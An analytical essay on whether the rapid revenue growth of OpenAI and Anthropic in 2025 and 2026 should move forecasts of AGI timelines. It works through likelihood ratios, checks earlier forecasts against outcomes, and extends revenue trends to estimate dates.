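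Spending per customer can rise so fast partly because of how Anthropic charges. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use and only $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A subscription limits what each user pays, but a company that pays by usage and runs coding agents all night pays for every hour.

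Surveys of American firms fit this picture. About 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau figure in Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), and about 22% had done so eight months later. The number of adopting firms therefore grew 1.2-fold while the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold. If firms everywhere followed the American pattern and household spending grew at the same rate as business spending, revenue per adopting firm almost tripled. Second Thoughts says the 18% figure tells "us exactly nothing", which is about right if the figure is used alone, because a firm that tried a chatbot counts the same as one that runs thousands of agents.

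Revenue could keep growing for some time under long timelines, even if existing customers stopped spending more, because nearly four in five US firms have yet to adopt AI. It is harder to say which view the ninefold rise in spending supports. Customers may be finding more uses for AI's existing abilities or paying for new ones, and the retention rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why short timelines can do without fast revenue

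In *AI 2027*, the decisive use of AI happens inside the company that builds it. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a similar plan, a business built around "closing the loop", in which AI improves the next generation of AI. He notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. But when Anthropic's own researchers use Claude, the company records a cost and no revenue.

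Internal use of AI can even reduce revenue. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, sells the use of 70 to customers and keeps 30 for research. If its AI becomes so good at research that the company moves 20 units from customers to research, its research speeds up, but at constant prices its sales fall by almost 30%.

A developer may also have models that it doesn't sell. Zvi mentions two rival models, Wonder and Argon, that were still being evaluated when Anthropic filed. Security concerns can delay a model even before it is trained, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new one for that reason. Revenue reflects the models on sale, which may be less capable than the best that exist.

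Someone with short timelines can also accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion, since the milestone doesn't depend on how quickly companies adopt AI. They disagree about whether slow adoption elsewhere would hold back progress in the laboratories.

Short timelines might require fast revenue growth because research costs money, which is why FutureSearch looked into revenue. But a company can also pay for research with money from investors. Zvi reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and had about $131 billion on hand, compared with computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. However, its commitments for future computing total roughly $800 billion, and investors would be unlikely to cover those for long if customers lost interest. Short timelines therefore require continued funding, which is a weaker requirement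 than revenue growing fivefold a year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Dated forecasts offer a partial check on what people expected. In September 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) gave Anthropic's projection of its run rate for the end of that year, along with outside estimates for OpenAI. The newsletter Augment Pulse gives Anthropic's reported projection for the second quarter of 2026. Burnham's article gives OpenAI's plan, and a leaked Anthropic document contained the projection for 2029.

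| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, end of 2025 | By September 2025 | $9B | About $9B |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | September 2025 | $15B to $20B | About $20B |
| Anthropic's revenue, Q2 2026 | First half of 2026 | $10.9B | $11.56B |
| OpenAI's revenue growth, 2026 | Q3 2025 | 2.3-fold | On course for at least 2.4-fold |
| OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 (FutureSearch's median) | May 2025 | $39B | About $50B in September 2026 |
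| Anthropic's revenue, 2029 | By May 2026 | About $150B | $67.8B a year in Q3 2026 |

Forecasts for a few months ahead were accurate. Longer-range forecasts have mostly been too low or look likely to be. The clearest case is FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI, which the company passed about nine months early. Anthropic's projection for 2029 could still prove right, but only if the company's growth slows to about 30% a year.

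OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, followed by growth of 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, which would take it to nearly $100 billion. Burnham could find no company that had grown from around $10 billion to $100 billion that quickly, and he concluded from this history that OpenAI would probably not manage it. He added that its existing threefold growth was the best argument in its favor. Growth in 2026 has so far matched or exceeded the plan. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, and its run rate at the start of the year implies at least $5 billion in the first. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, the year's total will be almost $32 billion, or 2.4 times the 2025 figure. Burnham's doubt remains open because it was about the whole rise to $100 billion.

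Other people misjudged how much customers would spend. In June 2026, when much of the growth was already public, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. According to the prospectus, it was about 900%. Azhar says in the Excess Returns interview that he was surprised that the industry was growing roughly as fast in the summer of 2026 as in the previous December. Zvi quotes someone named Charles who had bet against Anthropic's run rate growing tenfold in 2026. Charles had expected to lose, but after the slower third quarter he gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

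The outcome was most embarrassing for those who inferred weak demand from flat adoption surveys, as Mint's article did a few months before revenue took off. They were sceptical about demand and returns on investment, but those doubts don't imply any particular date for the milestone. Narayanan and Kapoor made no testable revenue forecast, so the growth neither disproved nor confirmed one. Erdil based his long-timeline forecast on extrapolating revenue growth, so fast growth in itself didn't surprise him.

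The revenue path behind *AI 2027* has held up well by comparison. Its leading company reaches just under $100 billion a year in mid-2027, and OpenAI would need only to double its September 2026 revenue by then to match it. Anthropic was already earning revenue at a rate of $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter. These figures mostly support the scenario's total, because two thirds of that revenue was supposed to come from agents and the companies' headline figures don't report agent revenue separately.

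Timelines and revenue forecasts were also less connected than one might expect. FutureSearch helped write the most prominent short-timelines scenario of 2025, but a month after its publication, the firm's median forecast was that OpenAI's revenue would only double each year.

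## Calculating how far a growth figure should move a belief

People who expect the milestone soon could have accepted anything from a doubling of revenue to a tenfold rise, and so could many who expect it late. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a forecaster therefore has to give each view a range of growth rates and decide how probable each part of the range is. The ranges and priors below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

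### The basic calculation

Suppose the annual growth factor follows a *lognormal* distribution under both views, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, twice the median and half the median are equally far from the median. Let the median growth factor be 5 under short timelines and 3 under long timelines, since both views allow fast growth but short timelines fit the fastest growth somewhat better.

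Let σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of growth, be 0.7 under both views. Because e^0.7 is about 2, growth then has about a two-thirds probability of falling within a factor of two of the median. This range is 2.5 to 10 times under short timelines and 1.5 to 6 times under long timelines, so the two ranges overlap a lot.

If revenue grows 7-fold in a year, the natural logarithm of that growth is 0.34 above that of the short-timelines median, 5, and 0.85 above that of the long-timelines median, 3. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.7, gives distances of 0.48 and 1.21 standard deviations. The height of a bell curve at z standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2), which is 0.891 for short timelines and 0.481 for long timelines. The likelihood ratio is 0.891 / 0.481, or about 1.85.

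A forecaster who gives short timelines a 30% probability and long timelines 70% has prior odds of 0.43 on short timelines. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.85 gives odds of 0.79, or a probability of 44%. If revenue grows 3-fold instead, the likelihood ratio is about 0.77 and the probability of short timelines falls from 30% to 25%.

When σ is the same under both views, the calculation reduces to one line, in which g is the observed growth factor:

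likelihood ratio = (g / √(5 × 3))^(ln(5/3) / σ²)

Annual growth of about 3.9 times, the square root of 15, leaves the odds unchanged. Faster growth favours short timelines over long ones, and slower growth does the reverse. The actual growth of about fivefold a year gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which raises a 30% probability of short timelines to 36%. Across the plausible range of fourfold to sevenfold growth, the ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.85 and the resulting probability from 31% to 44%.

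The medians also affect the ratio, but less than one might think. In 2025, projections for OpenAI ranged from revenue doubling each year to tripling each year. With medians of 3 and 2 instead of 5 and 3, fivefold growth gives a ratio of 1.8. If both views had the same median, the ratio would be 1 at any growth rate.

The calculation should compare how likely the observed 7-fold growth was under short and long timelines. Using the chance of *at least* 7-fold growth instead gives 32% under short timelines and 11% under long timelines, a ratio of 2.8. That ratio wrongly counts the chance of 15-fold and 20-fold growth in favor of short timelines, even though neither happened.

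### How vague the predictions were

The result depends heavily on σ. The table shows how the result changes if each view predicts growth more or less precisely, always starting from a 30% probability of short timelines.

| σ | Usual range, short timelines | Usual range, long timelines | Ratio and posterior at 7-fold growth | Ratio and posterior at 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 | 2.0 to 4.5 | 6.6, so 74% | 0.44, so 16% |
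| 0.7 | 2.5 to 10 | 1.5 to 6.0 | 1.85, so 44% | 0.77, so 25% |
| 1.0 | 1.8 to 14 | 1.1 to 8.2 | 1.35, so 37% | 0.88, so 27% |

"Usual" means about two times in three. The medians and the observation are the same in every row, but 7-fold growth is strong evidence in the first row and weak evidence in the last. An observation is weaker evidence when the predictions are vague, because a view that allowed for almost any outcome becomes only slightly more or less likely after one is observed.

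This calculation can be used to check strong claims about revenue. JoshYou, a commenter replying to Schubert, says Anthropic's growth in 2026 is "strongly suggestive" of imminent transformative AI, though not proof of it. If that means a likelihood ratio of 10, then with medians of 5 and 3 and 7-fold growth, σ would have to be about 0.36. People holding either view would have had to predict revenue growth to within a factor of 1.4 two-thirds of the time, and few people were nearly that accurate.

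80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes a group of forecasters, relatively bullish about AI, who predicted at the start of 2025 that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would grow 2.5-fold that year, to $16 billion. It grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion, or 1.9 times the forecast. If σ is 0.4, a miss at least that large in either direction would happen about 12% of the time, compared with 37% if σ is 0.7. One miss can't settle which value is right, but it makes 0.4 look too low.

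FutureSearch's May 2025 forecast of OpenAI's revenue suggests a σ in between. Its 80% interval for mid-2027 ran from $11 billion to $70 billion, which implies about 0.5 a year if the errors in different years are independent. At that σ, fivefold growth gives a ratio of 1.7 and sevenfold growth gives 3.4.

σ also need not be equal under the two views. A company on the verge of the milestone might sell its best models or keep them for its own research. Revenue may also lag because AI takes time to spread through the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the median gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields at four years, and expects that in most cases the second will arrive before the first has finished spreading. If short timelines are compatible with such different revenue paths, their σ should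 be larger.

Setting σ to 1.0 for short timelines and leaving it at 0.7 for long timelines lowers the ratio at 7-fold growth from 1.85 to about 1.4. It also makes a year in which revenue halved count as evidence for short timelines, because the wider curve is higher far from its centre. That result is not credible. The lognormal shape was chosen for convenience, and there is little reason to trust it far outside the range in which people made forecasts.

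### Which growth figure to put in

Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised 700% over the six months before his July 2026 recording, and at an annualised 1,600% over the last three. Those rates are growth factors of 8 and 17. If we enter them into the formula without adjustment and set σ to 0.7, we get ratios of 2.1 and 4.7. The six-month figure then raises the 30% to 48%, and the three-month figure raises it to 67%.

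Using a full-year σ here is a mistake because annualised figures from shorter periods vary much more. If growth in each quarter is independent, an annualised figure based on m months needs a σ that is √(12/m) times as large. For three months, σ is 1.4, and the likelihood ratio for 17-fold growth drops from 4.7 to about 1.5. For six months, σ is about 1.0, and the likelihood ratio for 8-fold growth is also about 1.5. Either growth figure now raises a 30% probability to 38% or 39%.

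Picking the most striking year creates a similar problem. You and Bye's run rates imply growth of 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and the corrected rate for 2026 is about 7 times. The ratios for the three years are 0.79, 1.22 and 1.85. Growth in 2024 was slightly below the break-even point, so it counted a little towards long timelines. If the three years are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.8, which is no more than the ratio for 2026 alone.

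The three years' growth figures probably aren't independent. A forecaster who misjudged how much businesses would pay for AI in one year probably misjudged it the same way the next year. In the extreme case, all three years share a single error, so they count as one observation of average growth (4.7 times), and the ratio is only 1.2.

### Adding a middle case

So far the 70% on long timelines has included everyone who expects the milestone between 2031 and 2041. It is better to treat theirs as a separate, middle view. Suppose this view has a median of 4 times a year, σ is 0.7 for all three views, and the priors are 30% for short timelines, 30% for the middle view and 40% for long timelines.

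With three views, the forecaster multiplies each prior by the height of that view's curve at the observed growth, then divides each product by their total. For 7-fold growth:

- short timelines: 0.30 × 0.891 = 0.267
- middle case: 0.30 × 0.726 = 0.218
- long timelines: 0.40 × 0.481 = 0.192

The total is 0.677, so the posteriors are about 39%, 32% and 28%. Short timelines gain 9 percentage points, rather than the 14 in the two-view calculation, because much of the remaining probability now belongs to a view on which the growth was nearly as likely. The probability of the middle case hardly changes. With fivefold growth, the posteriors are 34%, 32% and 34%, so a forecaster who had leaned towards long timelines would end up with almost no preference.

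### What slow revenue would have meant

The ratio for fast growth is above 1 in all these examples, but that is because of the chosen medians. Someone who holds the strong form of the claim, that revenue growth is no evidence at all, could reject those medians. A better test for that person is to ask what slow growth would have implied about timelines.

If AI revenue had grown by 20% in 2026, many people would surely have taken this as a sign that AI was nowhere near replacing office workers. Some drew a similar conclusion in 2025. 80,000 Hours quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". It also lists the gap between demonstrations and practical use as one reason forecasts moved to later dates that year.

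If slow revenue would have counted against short timelines, fast revenue has to count for them. This rule is known as *conservation of expected evidence*, and it follows from the way probabilities add up:

P(S) = P(S given fast) × P(fast) + P(S given slow) × P(slow)

The prior is a weighted average of the posteriors after fast growth and after slow growth, so if one is below the prior, the other must be above it. Likewise, the probabilities of fast and slow growth add up to 1 under each view, so if slow growth was less probable under short timelines than under long ones, fast growth was more probable under short timelines.

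The rule doesn't require fast and slow growth to move a belief by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster gives fast growth a 95% chance under short timelines and 80% under long ones. Fast growth has a ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, and raises a 30% probability of short timelines to about 34%. Slow growth has a ratio of 5/20, or 0.25, and lowers the same 30% to about 10%. This forecaster can reasonably treat slow growth as strong evidence against short timelines and fast growth as only weak evidence for them. The small rise was more likely than the large fall, so the two cancel on average.

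But only someone who expected fast growth can say this. Suppose a forecaster gave fast growth a 20% chance and would have lowered their probability of short timelines from 30% to 25% after slow growth. Their probabilities after fast and slow growth, weighted by the chance of each, must average 30%, so fast growth has to raise their probability of short timelines to 50%. Wiblin says that revenue in 2026 grew faster than he or almost anyone anticipated, so most people are closer to this forecaster than to one who expected fast growth.

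To hold the strong form consistently, someone must accept that flat revenue would not have been evidence either. They might get partway to consistency by distinguishing between kinds of evidence, since the rule applies to one kind of observation at a time. Patel's complaint was about how useful AI was in practice, and he made it in a year when revenue grew almost fivefold, so he clearly wasn't judging by revenue. Still, anyone who treated disappointing workplace impressions as evidence needs a reason to ignore strong sales.

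### What revenue adds to test results

Most people who follow AI revenue also follow AI's test results. The two overlap as evidence because better models tend to score higher and sell better. A forecaster who updates on the scores and then treats the revenue as entirely new evidence counts part of the same improvement twice.

Two measures of capability come up most often. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into a single number. Another reply to Schubert defends METR's trend partly by arguing that time horizons correlate very well with the ECI. That is a good reason to trust both measures, but it also means that they overlap, so counting both in full would count some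 of the same evidence twice.

With *C* for what is already known about capability and *R* for revenue, the rule for updating on both is:

P(S given C and R) / P(L given C and R) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [P(C given S) / P(C given L)] × [P(R given S and C) / P(R given L and C)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio for revenue *given* known capability. It compares how probable the revenue was under each view, for someone who had already seen the test results.

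In an invented example, strong test results have an 80% chance under short timelines and a 40% chance under long ones. Under either timeline, revenue has a 70% chance of growing fast if test results are strong and a 20% chance if they are weak. The chance of fast revenue growth is then 60% under short timelines (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 40% under long ones (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2), which makes it 1.5 times as likely under short timelines.

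Now test results are strong, with a ratio of 2, and revenue also grows fast. Fast revenue has a ratio of 1.5 on its own, but once the forecaster knows that test results are strong, fast revenue has a 70% chance under both views. Its ratio is then 1, so it adds no further evidence. The combined ratio is 2, which moves the forecaster's belief from 30% to 46%. Multiplying 2 by 1.5 would wrongly give a ratio of 3 and move it to 56%.

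In practice, revenue probably adds some evidence beyond test results, because it depends on things that tests miss. Wiblin points out that AI does best at tasks with quick, checkable feedback, and that most jobs are messier. If customers were paying for messy work, it would show up in revenue before it showed up in benchmarks. Suppose that, given strong test results, fast revenue growth has a 75% chance under short timelines and a 65% chance under long ones. The likelihood ratio for revenue is then 1.15, and the final posterior for short timelines is 50% rather than 46%.

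The 2025 forecasts give a rough idea of how much we can still learn from revenue once we know capability. The forecasters were about right, on average, about AI's performance on capability measures, but they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. In the lognormal calculation, knowing capability should bring the two medians closer together, because both are now for revenue from the same models, but it may not shrink σ much. With medians of 4.5 and 4 and σ at 0.6, 7-fold growth gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, down from 1.85.

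The events of 2026 also show that revenue growth can accelerate without faster progress on tests. By Wiblin's account, the ECI has risen at a fairly steady pace since September 2024, while combined revenue growth went from about threefold to sevenfold a year. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that AI may simply have become useful enough to adopt widely, and You and Bye later offered much the same explanation. The acceleration would then be new information about customers, which people with long timelines could easily accept.

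How much revenue adds also depends on how far someone trusts the tests. Bouchard cites several critics of METR's chart, one of whom thinks it should not change anyone's views at all, and concludes that if they are right, revenue is the only new evidence left. Bouchard meant this as an objection to Schubert, but it also affects how much weight the critics should give revenue. If they reject the test results, revenue no longer overlaps with other evidence, so they should give it the full ratio rather than the reduced one.

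Forecasting methods can overlap in the same way. The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that its three methods, one of them based on revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. But a single improvement in coding models pushes all three in the same direction, which makes their agreement less encouraging.

A related error is waiting for predictable news before updating. In November 2026, many people shortened their timelines after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks they moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks. A forecaster who expects a report to support short timelines should make most of the update before reading it.

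### How far forecasters moved

In 2025, AI revenue grew about twice as fast as bullish forecasters had expected. Over the same year, according to 80,000 Hours, the consensus forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033. Other news mattered more than revenue, such as the discovery that training AI to reason about maths and code didn't make it much better at booking flights or organising events.

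Wiblin shortened his AGI timeline by a year in 2026. Besides revenue, he lists four developments that point to an earlier AGI: useful AI agents arrived about a year before he expected them; Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own research; Anthropic's very large model Mythos brought capabilities forward by about three months; and running AI for longer on each task cost less than he had feared. He counts AI's continuing trouble with messy work as evidence against an earlier AGI, including the case of an AI-managed café in Stockholm whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

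METR's time horizons, perhaps the most closely watched trend in AI, didn't change his view at all, because they kept doubling every four months as he had expected. This is usually the right response, because an observation that matches a forecaster's overall expectation tends to be near the break-even point between the views, where the ratio is about 1.

He doesn't say how much of the year came from revenue. If the five favourable developments count equally and the café and similar failures cancel out one of them, each is worth about three months. If the failures cancel out three, each is worth six. Both figures may overstate revenue's separate contribution, because customers bought the useful agents, which makes the agents and the rising sales largely the same event.

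Moving a forecast forward by a year is also a smaller update than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance by 2031 and a 35% chance by 2032 (these figures are also invented). Bringing every date forward by a year raises the 2031 figure to 35%, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.26 for all the evidence combined. Under the equal split, revenue accounts for a ratio of between 1.06 and 1.12. That is near the 1.2 from the calculation that took capability into account and well below the 1.85 from the one that ignored it.

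Other forecasters moved further without using revenue. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group's model was then based on METR's time horizons. When the group added revenue and coding uplift in August, its timelines shortened only slightly, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

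In a March 2026 passage that Wiblin quotes, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working for the US government, wrote that the strong numerical evidence against transformative AI arriving soon was gone, and that forecasters were "flying blind". He added that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He was not saying that evidence for short timelines had arrived.

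He doesn't mention revenue in that passage, but revenue is a good example of what he describes. When OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $2 billion a year, their low sales were a decent reason to think AI wasn't about to replace office workers. Suppose this evidence had a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the probability of short timelines from 30% to 18%. If revenue in 2026 is about equally probable under both views, the ratio for the whole history is 1 and the forecaster is back at 30%. The growth in between must then have a ratio of 2, which cancels the earlier evidence. So someone who had counted low revenue against short timelines should now raise their estimate a lot, while someone who first considers revenue in 2026 has no reason to change theirs.

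By November, Christiano had gone much further, telling Patel there was a reasonable chance that AI systems would be much better than humans at almost everything within a year, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). His reasons had little to do with sales. In the lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he pointed to a burst of AI results in mathematics in October and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way.

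Revenue growth had slowed by then, and the podcast discussed why it had slowed when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. The slowdown gives little reason to accept or resist Christiano's conclusion. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 4.8-fold in the third quarter, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06 with σ at 1.4, the value needed for a single quarter's data.

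## Projecting the revenue trend to a date

Revenue growth alone shifts the odds between short and long timelines only slightly. Many forecasters also use it to estimate a date, by extending the trend until revenue reaches a level they associate with AGI or the automation of remote work. Three such projections, made between April 2025 and August 2026, put their milestones between the end of 2026 and the mid-2040s.

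Each one needs a growth rate and a *revenue threshold*, the amount that AI companies will be earning when the milestone arrives. If revenue is R today, the threshold is T, and revenue grows g-fold every year, the wait in years is:

ln(T / R) / ln(g)

Revenue that grows tenfold a year, for example, takes two years to grow a hundredfold. The formula holds only while g stays the same, and forecasters disagree mostly about whether it will.

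### The three projections

The earliest dates come from an argument that circulated among forecasters in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and perhaps it will keep growing at that rate. The argument's other premise is that the leading AI company will earn between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. AGI should then arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range, and the end of 2028, when it would reach the top. AGI here means the point at which losing its AIs would slow AI research more than losing its humans, which is closer to the Automated Coder than to the automation of all remote work.

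The upper end of the range is $10 trillion a year because a company earning that much would take in nearly a tenth of world output, and the AI industry as a whole perhaps half or more, which is hard to imagine without AGI. The lower end, $100 billion, is more of a placeholder. The argument's proponent chose it because Anthropic would be earning that much at the end of 2026, and AGI within that year seemed unlikely. The earliest date in the forecast therefore comes from an opinion about when AGI will arrive, not from revenue.

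Erdil worked out his threshold from wages. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is roughly a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Most countries have proportionally fewer such jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

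Erdil then projected the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers. If Nvidia kept growing at the same percentage rate, roughly doubling each year, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been adding a fairly steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil thought this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, rather than halving as it does when revenue grows by a fixed amount. He used the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

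In August 2026 the AI Futures Project linked revenue to AI capability instead of to time. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much the leading developer would be earning when it had an Automated Coder.

Unlike a trend drawn against time, this lets revenue growth change when technical progress does. If companies built data centres more slowly and the index rose by only 7.5 points a year, revenue would grow 3.2-fold a year instead of tenfold. If AI sped up AI research, revenue growth would speed up too.

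The forecasters note that revenue also depends on how much computing power a developer uses to serve customers and on its profit margin, and that it may not be an exponential function of the index. They use judgement to allow for these weaknesses. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used fivefold to sevenfold a year as their median.

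### Whose revenue grows tenfold

Anthropic has nearly kept up the trend of tenfold annual growth. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates the company's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. To grow tenfold in 2026, Anthropic needed to grow another 11% in the last two months of the year, and it had grown 14% in October alone.

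But most of that growth came early in the year. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that the run rate had already passed $65 billion by the end of July. It therefore rose by at most 25% over the next three months, equivalent to growing at most about 2.4-fold in a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate". To stay on the trend, Anthropic would need a run rate of about $900 billion at the end of 2027.

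The tenfold argument also uses Anthropic's growth rate but sets its threshold by the leading company's revenue, and until 2026 the leading company was OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate was about $6 billion at the end of 2024 and $20 billion a year later, and Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026. The leader's revenue grew 3.3-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 5.4-fold in 2026, though the 2026 figure slightly overstates growth because Anthropic counts cloud sales in full and OpenAI doesn't. Anthropic grew faster partly because it was catching up, which it can't do now that it is ahead. If its run rate grows fivefold a year from October 2026, it will reach $10 trillion in the autumn of 2029 instead of at the end of 2028.

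The AI Futures Project's method may have the same problem. Tenfold revenue growth for every 15 points on the index matches Anthropic's record, but the leading company's revenue grew only about fourfold a year between the end of 2024 and October 2026. With the index rising 15 points a year, that is tenfold for every 24 points. The project assumes fivefold to sevenfold growth a year, or tenfold for every 18 to 21 points, which corrects for most of the difference.

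Erdil uses Nvidia's revenue, but the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic seems a better match for his $20 trillion threshold, which is a wage bill. If employers spent that money on AI instead of workers, it would go first to the companies selling the AI, and Nvidia would receive only a share. Nvidia's revenue also partly reflects what investors expect, because Nvidia earns its money when a company builds a data centre, often before anyone has paid for the AI that will run there.

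In early 2025, the choice of series would have made little difference to Erdil's projected date. The two developers' combined revenue of $6.5 billion, growing 3.1-fold a year as it had in 2024, would have reached $20 trillion in about seven years. The dates diverged later, when the developers' growth accelerated. By August 2026, extending their revenue at fivefold a year gave a date of late 2029 for $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue has kept doubling every year even after passing $100 billion, so the slowdown Erdil expected has not yet appeared in his series either.

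### How a slowdown changes the date

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion a year in August 2026 would have to grow 190-fold, or double about seven and a half times, to reach $20 trillion. This would take 2.3 years if revenue grew tenfold a year, 3.3 years at fivefold and 4.8 years at threefold. All of these are short timelines. The starting figure matters little, since using $100 billion instead adds less than three weeks at threefold growth.

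If revenue initially triples each year but its growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as on Erdil's path, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months, the second nearly eleven, and the seventh more than five years. Revenue reaches the threshold in about 21 years if the rate drops in a step at each doubling, and in 25 years if it declines smoothly. With the same starting revenue, starting growth rate and threshold as before, the date moves from 2031 to around 2050.

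The table gives the number of years from August 2026 to $20 trillion for other combinations, with the rate declining smoothly.

| Share of growth rate lost per doubling | Starting at threefold | Starting at fivefold | Starting at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 17 | 12 |
| 40% | 58 | 40 | 28 |
| 50% (same dollar increase every year) | 172 | 118 | 82 |

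The middle column starts from the best estimate of actual growth. In that column, a 10% loss per doubling gives short timelines, a 20% loss gives the middle case, and a 30% loss gives long timelines. A forecaster can't tell a 10% loss from a 30% one using only a few quarters of noisy revenue figures.

Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% wasn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That claim was too strong even in 2025. If Nvidia's revenue had started out doubling every year and lost 10% of its growth rate with each doubling, it would have reached $20 trillion in about eleven years. At 2026 growth rates, a mild slowdown delays the projected date by only a year or two.

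The result also depends on what "growth rate" means. In the table, losing 30% makes each doubling take 1.43 times as long as the one before, which matches Erdil's usage. If the 30% instead comes off the yearly percentage increase, growth of 200% becomes 140% and then 98%. Starting with revenue tripling in a year, this gives about 14 years, which falls in the middle case.

Revenue growth nearly always slows as companies get bigger, but the histories of other companies don't settle how much AI revenue growth will slow. No company has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so on that record alone, AI revenue would never reach that size. A forecaster who rejects this conclusion has to argue from what the technology can do that AI is different.

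Erdil's explanation is that AI will eventually speed up economic growth, and AI revenue growth with it, but only after automating much of the economy. He doubts that AI can greatly accelerate AI research before then, because research is messier than it looks from outside and depends on computing power for experiments. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. People with short timelines tend to think such a speedup is likely, and if they are right, revenue growth might not slow at all. So each side chooses a row of the table largely based on the timeline it already believes in.

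Under Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that came up in the 2026 debate, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its usual mathematical form, a three-year-old trend has a 3 / (3 + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. That would give fivefold growth a 48% chance of lasting the 3.3 years needed to reach $20 trillion. But the rule ignores size, so the odds are the same whether a company needs $4 billion or $4 trillion of new sales to double its revenue.

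Financial analysts expected a much sharper slowdown than Erdil did. In the first half of 2026, an HSBC analyst projected that Anthropic's revenue would be $241 billion in 2030, and the investment firm Coatue Management predicted $200 billion in 2031. From the October 2026 run rate, revenue would have to grow only about 35% a year to reach the HSBC figure. Such forecasts have mostly been too low so far, but they show how much lower a projection can be when the forecaster starts from how companies normally grow.

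### How much revenue goes with the milestone

Erdil's threshold assumes that AI will cost about as much as the workers it replaces, but it could cost much less. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update points out that if several developers sell equally good models, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them, and revenue could stay modest while capability keeps rising. Another participant in the 2026 debate put the value of the world's knowledge work at about $35 trillion a year and the value of AI to its users at about six times what they pay. On those figures, AI could replace all of that work with revenue of roughly $6 trillion a year.

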